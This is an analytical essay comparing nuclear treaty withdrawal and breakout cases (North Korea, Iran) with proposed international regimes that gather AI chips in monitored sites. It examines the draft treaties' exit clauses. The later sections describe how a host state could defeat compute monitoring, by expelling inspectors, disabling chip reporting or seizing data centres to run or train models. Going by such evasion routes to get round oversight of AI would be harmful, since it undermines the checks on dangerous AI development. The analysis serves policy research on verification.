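Neither condition would have covered the 8,000 rods at Yongbyon, because North Korea had built the reactor and made the fuel itself. Similarly, a supplier's clause could apply to Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which Russia built and supplies with fuel, but not to the enrichment plants, which Iran built itself using technology it had obtained secretly. A state planning a weapons programme has good reason to keep imported equipment out of it.

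### What Resolution 1887 changed

On 24 September, at a meeting of heads of state and government, the UN Security Council (2009) unanimously adopted Resolution 1887. The resolution endorsed both of these export conditions but left each exporter free to decide whether to follow them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*, the right of return would extend to plutonium or enriched uranium the buyer had produced with the imported goods. The Council also urged exporters to require safeguards that would continue if the buyer ended its agreements with the IAEA. A White House fact sheet called these measures "important norms".

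The Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, which was already the rule under the general law of treaties. The promise would have helped a little in 2003, when eight weeks passed between the IAEA Board's vote to report North Korea and the Council's meeting on the case on 9 April. But a permanent member can still veto any action the Council might take once it meets.

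The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* had earlier accused the Council of dodging the harder question of whether North Korea should be allowed to leave the treaty and then use its known plutonium plant for weapons. Resolution 1887 set no general rule on this either. A 2018 Carnegie Endowment review called it "disturbing" that governments had adopted no measures after 2003 comparable to the earlier reforms that had helped inspectors look for undeclared material.

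The NPT's members could have agreed on a common response to withdrawal, but their review conferences work by consensus, and those of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without a substantive agreement, mostly because of disputes over other subjects. The 2010 conference adopted a 64-point action plan, but none of the points dealt with withdrawal. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), prepared for the 2026 conference, again listed "discouraging withdrawal" among the matters to settle. A review conference cannot amend the treaty, so in 2026 Article X still gave Iran the same right to leave that North Korea had claimed in 2003.

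### Iran's uranium before the strikes

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. In 2015 Iran made a deal with six major powers that limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and gave the IAEA extra monitoring rights. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium and about 90 per cent in typical weapons material. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the deal's limits in stages.

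The IAEA's monitoring of the programme also shrank in stages. Since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In June 2022, when the Board criticised Iran over undeclared nuclear material, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, which had supported monitoring under the 2015 deal. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium there. Other states therefore knew how much enriched uranium Iran had, but no longer knew how many centrifuges it had.

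The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium in all forms on 13 June 2025, the date of the last estimate. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that portion and estimated the rest from operating records. Another 184.1 kg was enriched to 20 per cent. Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

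The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten 25 kg significant quantities. This fits the IAEA assessment, reported by Shafaq News, that the material would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Most of the work of enrichment was already complete. Engineers measure that work in separative work units, which they calculate as

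*S* = *P*·*V*(*p*) + *T*·*V*(*t*) − *F*·*V*(*f*), with *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

where *P*, *T* and *F* are the kilograms of product, leftover uranium and starting material, and *p*, *t* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. One significant quantity at 90 per cent is about 28 kg of uranium. To make it from natural uranium with leftovers at 0.3 per cent takes about 5,400 units. To make it from 49 kg of Iran's 60 per cent material, with leftovers at 20 per cent, takes about 62.

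### The strikes of June 2025 and the end of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities from the next day until 24 June, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

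The timing kept inspectors from ever visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had just declared. They were due there on 13 June, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 9 September in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for inspections after the attacks. Grossi told the Board that by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the sites that the strikes had not hit (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information on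 the stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

Iran argues that its attackers caused the IAEA's loss of knowledge about its uranium. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that the agency was blaming the victim, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. He is largely right about how the gap began, because the agency was still measuring the stock until the 2025 strikes. His argument does less to explain why the gap has lasted. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the strikes did not affect, and by June 2026 Iran was withholding access to most of those too.

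### The return of UN sanctions

The Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 deal, but an unusual procedure known as snapback could restore them. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this, because a veto could only block the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.

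France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure in August 2025. The Council did not vote to continue sanctions relief, and the old sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. The sanctions resolutions also require Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, which is one of the duties Goldschmidt wanted to make automatic.

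Snapback came closest to testing his idea, and it worked as a voting procedure. But several states, including Russia and China, rejected the result as legally flawed. Governments still have to carry out an automatic decision, and those that would have vetoed it can refuse. The IAEA has been unable to check whether Iran obeyed the demand to stop enriching.

### War and diplomacy in 2026

In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked for access to verify the stock, but Iran refused, citing the attacks on the site.

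American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. The heaviest fighting had died down by the end of April, but neither side formally ended the war.

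On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents, Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum. A final agreement was to decide what would happen to the enriched uranium, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as one option, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of a later IAEA report. Pandey (2026) reported a week later, in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, that Grossi expected the memorandum to bring inspectors back to the enrichment sites. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, before inspectors had returned to those sites.

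The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, the first such report in 20 years, as Murphy (2026) wrote for Reuters. This was 454 days after the finding of non-compliance. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that the IAEA's Statute requires such a report, but the Board had repeatedly delayed it to give Iran time to change course. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes renewed fighting in the week of the vote, when the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan.

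Russia, China and Niger voted against the report. When the Security Council met to hear Grossi on 27 October, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Since both can veto further sanctions, the referral was largely symbolic.

In early December inspectors were still visiting the Bushehr power plant but none of the bombed sites. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said the IAEA could not demand access to those sites until it condemned the attacks on them. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran would not negotiate with the United States over its nuclear programme until the war had formally ended. Iran's terms included an end to the American naval blockade, reparations and the release of frozen assets.

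### Iran's parliament and the right to leave

Iranian lawmakers have repeatedly proposed leaving the NPT. A bill from the spring of 2026 would declare Iran's exit, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 deal, and endorse nuclear cooperation with friendly countries, according to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Its supporters argue that membership did not protect Iran's safeguarded plants from attack. They cite Article X, which permits withdrawal over "extraordinary events". Repeated bombing of nuclear plants fits that description at least as well as anything North Korea complained of in 2003.

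In September lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw from the NPT to parliament's Presiding Board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the government to consider leaving the treaty. The foreign ministry confirmed that officials were discussing withdrawal but said Iran remained a member, according to the Russian tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*.

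One lawmaker told TASS that the strikes had already pushed Iran out of the treaty, according to *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*. The claim has no legal effect, because a member must give three months' notice to leave. On 23 November the chairman of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said parliament would pass an exit law quickly once the country's leadership decided on it, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. By early December Iran had not given notice.

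Formally withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty might change little in practice for Iran. It has already kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium for about 17 months while remaining a member, whereas withdrawal under Article X would have required three months' notice. While Iran remains a member, other states can still call the refusal a breach, and inspections at Bushehr keep their existing legal basis. If it left, Iran would lose its claim to the treaty's protection and could no longer use the threat of withdrawal in bargaining.

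### How Iran differs from North Korea

| | North Korea, 2002–2003 | Iran, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | About 8,000 spent fuel rods with an estimated 25 kg of plutonium | 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and a larger stock at lower levels |
| Main step before weapons-grade material | Reprocessing in a plant that was ready | A small amount of further enrichment, in a plant that Iran would have to repair, build or have kept hidden |
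| End of inspection | North Korea expelled the inspectors | The IAEA withdrew them during the bombing, and Iran then refused access to the bombed sites |
| Location of the material | Known when the inspectors left, uncertain within months | Not verified since the first strikes |
| Use of force | None | Israel and the United States attacked before any known seizure |
| Board's report to the Security Council | 52 days after North Korea cut the pond seals | 454 days after the finding of non-compliance |
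| Withdrawal from the NPT | Announced on 10 January 2003 | Bills in parliament, but no notice |

Iran has not openly seized its uranium as North Korea seized the fuel rods, and nobody has shown publicly that it has diverted any, but the IAEA cannot rule out diversion. Enriched uranium is easier to move undetected than spent fuel rods because it is kept as a compound in cylinders that a truck can carry and that emit little radiation.

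### Longer breakout time or less warning

Defenders of the strikes can point out that the June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency's remote monitoring had found no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. If Iran has to build a new plant before it can use its uranium, the breakout time, *B*, is considerably longer than it was before the strikes.

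Trump went further in 2025, saying the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* found little evidence of how active the programme still was. In November 2026 the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests American intelligence still had gaps.

The gaps matter because the 60 per cent stock needs little further enrichment. If Iran had saved 170 of its more advanced centrifuges, each performing five separative work units a year, they could produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from that stock in just under four weeks. The IAEA estimates that converting such material into metal components would take another one to three weeks. The real time could be much longer, since Iran would need a working site, access to uranium that may lie behind blocked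 tunnels, and specialists who could avoid attention during a war. But a plant of this size would be far smaller than the main one at Natanz, and the IAEA has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since 2021.

Critics of the strikes give more weight to the detection delay, *D*. Before the attacks, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, so it would probably have noticed quickly if a large part of the uranium had disappeared. Suppose, with invented figures, that breakout would then have taken Iran six weeks and inspectors would have raised the alarm in two days, leaving 40 days of warning. If the strikes raised the breakout time to six months but foreign intelligence now needed five months to notice, other states would have only about a month to respond, even though a bomb would take much longer to build.

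Supporters could answer that a few weeks' warning was never worth much. This would have been a strong argument for governments that relied on the Security Council, but it is weaker for Israel and the United States, whose aircraft could attack within days. They could have used even a short warning, provided they could reach the uranium underground. By attacking before a breakout, they avoided relying on that warning. They also gave Iran a reason to keep the uranium's location secret, because anything it tells inspectors could help guide another strike. Iran already accuses both countries of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks.

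Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the enriched uranium was still at Isfahan. If so, the strikes may have added years to Iran's breakout time, since Iran would have to recover the material under close satellite observation and then enrich it further. If Iran moved some of it before or after the bombing, the gain could be much smaller. The gain also depends on how many centrifuges survived, but the loss of regular warning from inspectors is certain.

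## Proposals to gather AI chips in monitored sites, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who want governments to limit AI development have borrowed many ideas from nuclear safeguards, including declared sites and inspections. Most of this work is about catching secret violations, and it is less useful against a host state that openly takes over a declared facility, as North Korea did in 2002.

### Nuclear inspection as a model for chips

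Baker's 2023 study distinguishes between checking that declared nuclear facilities hold what the state has reported and finding facilities that the state has kept secret. Inspectors have done much better at the first task. Baker found no attempt by any state to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under NPT safeguards, not counting North Korea's open seizure of the fuel rods. But inspectors working only under the standard safeguards agreement missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. This record favours putting AI chips in declared facilities.

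Baker thinks states could accept such a system. Nearly all of them already disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost no more than nuclear inspections if the rules covered only the largest AI projects. Chips would have built-in mechanisms to help verify how their owners used them, and inspectors would visit to check these mechanisms for tampering. Baker recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it later, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones.

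Baker addresses open withdrawal only in a footnote. Governments abandoned all three special agreements with North Korea and Iran, "often openly", Baker observes, but the Agreed Framework and the 2015 Iran deal probably slowed both countries' weapons programmes while they lasted. That is a fair defence of the Agreed Framework, though it concerns the years before a breach and so does not help estimate how much time other states have once a breach begins.

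In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. They want warning signs that are "early and reliable", an idea they trace to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946. By early, they mean before a state has gained a meaningful advantage from its violation. They assume throughout that the violator is trying to hide, for example by building a data centre underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water.

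They group the methods by how much cooperation each one needs:

- **No permission from the suspected state.** Other governments can use satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Access to sites.** Inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- **Special features in the chips.** Chips report their location, or send an alert when someone uses them for an unauthorised purpose.

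A host state can end site visits immediately by expelling inspectors, and it could try to disable the reporting features in the chips. Other states would then have to rely mainly on methods that don't need the host's permission, as they did with North Korea in 2003. Wasil and colleagues leave responses to violations for future research.

Under one proposal in this literature, states would hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development elsewhere by withholding its key. This would still work against a state that acts openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a 2025 survey by Scher and Thiergart for the idea. Finke hopes for such a system but plans for governments not having one.

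### The draft agreement of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed proposal, a complete draft treaty with commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do so safely. They believe that such a system could cause human extinction, and that the halt might have to last for decades.

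The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council. A technical body under a Director-General would coordinate inspections, much as the IAEA's staff work under its Board of Governors. The draft sets different rules for training runs of different sizes, using numbers that Scher and colleagues describe as their best guesses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
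| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | The state reports the run in advance and opens its code and data to review; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| 10²² FLOP or less | No report or approval |

The main training cap is lower than the amount of computation some developers had already used. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much computation would produce a dangerous model. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability each year with about a third of the computation needed the year before. To preserve that margin,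 the draft bans research into more efficient training methods.

Because the cap is low, a state attempting a compute breakout would have to go far past it to gain an advantage. If the state seized a data centre and used 2025 methods to train a model with three times the permitted computation, the result would be comparable to DeepSeek-V3, which anyone could already download. Going much further past the cap would take longer, but that extra time would shrink by about two-thirds a year if researchers kept improving algorithms despite the ban.

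### Gathering and registering the chips

Article V of the draft would require each state to place every cluster of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The limit is also low enough that a cluster just below it would need about two years to reach the main training cap. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if fast connections link them, which makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting up hardware.

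Consolidation would let large data centres stay where they are, under their existing owners, if they accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. The technical body could ask a state to reduce the number of sites if there were too many to monitor.

States would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected. States would update it at least every 90 days. They would normally have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

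The 120-day deadline seems too short for the schedule that Scher and colleagues give in an appendix. They expect authorities to be monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the rest. Most of the world's capacity would still come under monitoring early, because relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips.

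Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A state could add undeclared chips to the capacity it seized, so they would matter in an open breakout as well as a secret one.

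The register would be most useful if the host state seized the chips. Like the IAEA's records of the fuel at Yongbyon, it would show other governments how much the state had taken, which is the main thing they need to know to estimate its breakout time. Governments that trusted the register would have less to argue about in the first days than governments had in 2003.

### Access for inspectors

Inspectors would have continuous access to declared facilities. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of computations to check that the operators had described them honestly. The draft suggests a team should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners.

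If the technical body could not confirm what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Nuclear safeguards have no equivalent rule. When the IAEA could no longer monitor the material in North Korea and Iran, it could report this and ask for access, but no physical safeguard took effect automatically. The shutdown rule would protect other states against an operator who obstructed inspectors while staying in the agreement. If the host state seized the site, however, it would control the power supply and could ignore the rule.

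Scher and colleagues rely on physical access because they do not trust the security of current chips. Based on an earlier estimate, they expect reliable remote monitoring to take two to five years to develop. They consider gathering the chips the only feasible option until then, short of destroying them. If remote monitoring did become reliable, governments might no longer need to gather the chips.

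States could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. Once the Council called for an inspection, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The Council would also need consensus for its other decisions, including a finding that a state had violated the agreement. The consensus rule recreates the veto problem that Baruch tried to solve in 1946.

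Neither veto would hide an open seizure. The veto over findings would matter more, since it could deny other states a formal decision on which to base sanctions. The draft partly compensates by giving the United States and China all the inspection data and letting each judge compliance independently. It also allows individual states to take "Protective Actions", including military ones, without a Council decision.

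The draft's timetable for disputes is much faster than the IAEA's. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify its conduct. In 2003 the IAEA's Board took 52 days to refer North Korea to the Security Council. The draft's deadlines are meant to be short enough that other states will wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

### What consolidation does to breakout time

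Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations "do not prevent overt violations", but they argue that gathering chips in monitored sites limits a state's ability to break out, because the chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. A state that expects others to disable its chips has less reason to seize them.

Consolidation would shorten the detection delay and help other states respond faster, because they would know where to act. It would not lengthen the breakout time, and might even shorten it a little, because chips in one well-connected facility are easier to use for a single training run than chips scattered across many sites. This effect would probably be small, since most of the capacity is already in large data centres.

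The 1994 crisis only partly supports the claim about disabling the chips. American planners knew where North Korea's fuel was, which made a response possible, but the danger to South Korea held them back. Under the draft agreement, this problem would be greatest for the two leading members, because both have nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips intact may make the breakout time too short for others to intervene. If governments instead dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild the ones it needed. They rejected this option because it would end the useful services that existing AI models provide. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

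The Agreed Framework carried a similar risk because it left the fuel rods and a working reprocessing plant in North Korea. Scher and colleagues have a better reason for accepting that risk, because AI chips have large civilian benefits and the spent fuel had almost none. But their proposal depends more on a quick response, since by their figures a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the main training cap in little more than a day.

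The draft tries to keep breakout times from getting shorter. The Executive Council could limit annual chip production so that states do not build up stocks they could use after leaving. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the Council's unanimous approval, based partly on the risk that the buyer would withdraw. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a country that joins, uses the benefits of membership to build up its own chip industry, and then leaves. The NPT has no general protection against the nuclear version of this strategy.

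### Twelve months' notice and no chips left behind

Article XV of the draft takes much of its exit clause from arms control treaties. A state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must notify the technical body 12 months in advance. The NPT requires three months' notice, the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days, and the Outer Space Treaty a year.

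The larger change is that, during those 12 months, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes sending its covered chips and advanced chip-making equipment abroad to a place the Council approves, or making them permanently inoperable under supervision. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find anything comparable in earlier withdrawal clauses.

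This duty would close a gap that NPT reformers have been unable to fix. Their proposed right of return would not have covered North Korea's home-built reactor or its fuel. The draft would cover every large chip cluster in the country, regardless of who made or paid for the chips. A state that complied fully would have almost no capacity for a breakout when it left.

North Korea left the NPT to continue its nuclear programme despite Security Council resolutions and sanctions, and the commentary concedes that these consequences "did not prove sufficient" to stop the programme. The commentary says barriers to withdrawal are necessary but hard to make work in practice. It mentions three possible additions: mutual kill switches, licences that chips would need from several states to keep running, and moving important infrastructure to third countries. The draft omits all three, and the commentary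 describes it as sticking to minimal deterrence methods.

### Finke's case for four months

Finke considers a similar cap on training but would let states leave on different terms. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. While the agreement was in force, any member could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice.

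Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a member might want to leave the agreement. A country outside it, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and Finke uses that figure. The fastest schedule for one of the very largest, which use about a gigawatt of power, is 12 months.

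Finke's notice period protects the state that is leaving, since he thinks a longer one could leave members bound while a rival overtakes them. The 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues mainly protect the states that stay. In their view, a shorter period would leave too little time to remove the chips and certify that none remained.

| | NPT | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
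| Notice | 3 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Accepted reason | Extraordinary events, as judged by the leaving state | The same | Extraordinary events |
| Main duty before leaving | State the reasons | Remove or disable chips and chip-making equipment | No removal duty proposed |
| Position after leaving | NPT safeguards agreement lapses | Other states may still act against dangerous AI development | Not specified |

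Finke's figure depends heavily on the size of the cap. He assumes that a training run at the cap needs about as much capacity as one American data centre contributes to a leading model. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is far lower than that, and a rival could build a site for it much faster. Finke acknowledges that construction times could fall if the agreement restricted smaller data centres, in which case four months would be too long by his own reasoning. He also notes that reliable monitoring of other countries' computing capacity would change the calculation, since members would detect a rival's effort earlier.

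A host state that seized a site would already have a finished data centre full of chips, so the scenario does not fit this case. The state could start training as soon as it had removed the monitoring equipment and prepared its software. Four months is an estimate of how long an outsider needs to catch up, and it is of little use for judging how much warning other members would have if one of them broke out.

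If no country outside the agreement could develop advanced AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. He cites disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships from 1922. But the naval treaty is an awkward example because, according to his appendix, any party could end it with two years' notice and without giving a reason, and Japan eventually did so.

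Leaving out an exit clause might not prevent withdrawals either. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a party may be able to leave such a treaty if circumstances have changed fundamentally and unexpectedly. He thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could be such a change. A government could then claim a right to leave without any agreed notice period.

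### How the two clauses would have worked in 2002

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and, by its own account, reprocessed the spent fuel from mid-January to the end of June. A four-month notice period would have ended on 10 May 2003. If North Korea worked at a steady rate, it had by then processed about 70 per cent of the rods and separated about 17 kg of plutonium, or two significant quantities. A twelve-month notice period would have ended on 10 January 2004, two days after North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker the empty spent-fuel pond.

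Neither period would have delayed the reprocessing, because North Korea had broken the seals before it gave notice. The duty to remove sensitive material before leaving would also have failed. North Korea had kept the rods for eight years as leverage, and a government that was leaving in order to use them would not have shipped them abroad. Similarly, a state might hand over its chips if it left an AI agreement because of the cost, but not if it left to use them for a forbidden training run.

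A long notice period would still have some legal value. The state would remain bound by the training cap and the inspection rules until the period expired, so other governments could treat the seizure as a clear breach. The IAEA made this argument in February 2003, when North Korea claimed that it had already left the NPT. With 12 months' notice, the IAEA could have kept making it for the rest of that year.

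Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would also gain less from claiming a quick withdrawal, as North Korea did. Article XV provides that a state that had left could still face Protective Actions if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The remaining members would therefore not treat its withdrawal as legal protection.

The draft keeps some weaknesses of the NPT's exit clause. It still lets the withdrawing state judge its own reasons, and does not even require the state to give them. The wording on the notice period is nearly the same, which leaves open Kirgis's question of whether a withdrawal without proper notice is void or only a breach of a promise. Article XV also has no rule on suspended notices, so a state could try to repeat North Korea's claim that an old notice had only one day left to run.

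Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out of the agreement, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a state without one is more likely to violate it. Requiring a state to surrender all its large chip clusters before it can lawfully leave could therefore make a violation more likely. A four-month exit without that requirement would be more attractive to use, but the other members would then face a former partner that still had all its chips.

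Neither clause therefore gives a state that has already seized its chips a strong reason to wait out the notice period. The threat of sanctions or force might restrain it, as might dependence on foreign suppliers, but both would exist without a notice period. Of the measures Scher and colleagues discuss, only those that give other states physical control over the chips could stop an uncooperative host from using them.

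### Political support in 2025 and 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. They judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development, but they pointed to growing public concern. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

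Finke wrote in 2026 that efforts towards an international agreement were still "in very early stages". He considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and the United Kingdom, but finds little polling in most other countries. He also reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Supporting a slower pace is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Neither Finke nor Scher and colleagues name a government that has agreed to consolidate its chips.

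Scher and colleagues sketch one hypothetical path on which consolidation would come late. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI development and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their data centres and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate caps and consolidation only in a third stage, while testing ways to verify how chips were being used.

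Going slowly would let more chips spread around the world, and governments might build secret data centres in the meantime. Developers might also train a model that was dangerous simply to run. Inspectors would then have to supervise the everyday use of AI models as well as their training, and Scher and colleagues expect supervising everyday use to be much more invasive. A host state that seized a data centre at that stage might not need to train anything, because it could immediately use the chips to run a model it already had.

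## How fast seized AI chips could be used, and what other states would see

The breakout time for seized AI chips depends on how the host state uses them. A state that seized a data centre could run the models already stored there, train one of them further, or train a new one. It could start running a model within hours, but training a new frontier model might take more than a year.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists compute breakout time among its open questions, including how long a state would need to build a secret data centre or start making chips in secret. A state that seizes a working data centre needs to do neither, so its breakout time depends on what it wants to do with the chips.

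### Running a model that is already there

Any suitable computers can run a trained model if they hold a copy of its weights, the numbers that make it up. Besides chips and electricity, the state would need the weights, some software and a few engineers who know the site. It could then use the model unsupervised without exceeding a training cap.

A government that seized a data centre's chips might also obtain model weights belonging to a company other than the site's owner. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation used for AI, reports that SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to outside customers, including the AI developers Anthropic and Google.

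*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes close monitoring of data centres and strong security to keep model weights from leaving them. These measures would help inspectors account for every running copy. The security would protect the weights from outside thieves, but it would also keep them on the host state's territory.

A large site could run many copies of a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model needs 200 billion operations to produce one token (a short piece of text), and that 100,000 H100s work at a tenth of their top speed. They would produce about 100 million tokens a second, enough for two million copies that each write 50 tokens a second. If anyone can download the model, the state gains only the ability to run more copies. It gains much more, from the first day, if the model is secret and unusually capable.

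### Training an old model further or a new one from the start

Developers often improve a finished model by training it on new examples, or by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing what works. To do this, a state would need weights it could modify, a set of examples or tasks, training software and specialists. Preparing the examples or tasks would probably take longer than the computation.

Scher and colleagues worry that a new method could get much more out of further training and undermine their draft agreement with little warning. They see an early sign of such a change in OpenAI's o-series models, which improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply.

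Training a new frontier model requires far more. The state would need tested code, a very large prepared dataset, a team that has run thousands of chips together, and steady power for weeks or months. It would also need fast connections between chips throughout the site, because they constantly exchange results.

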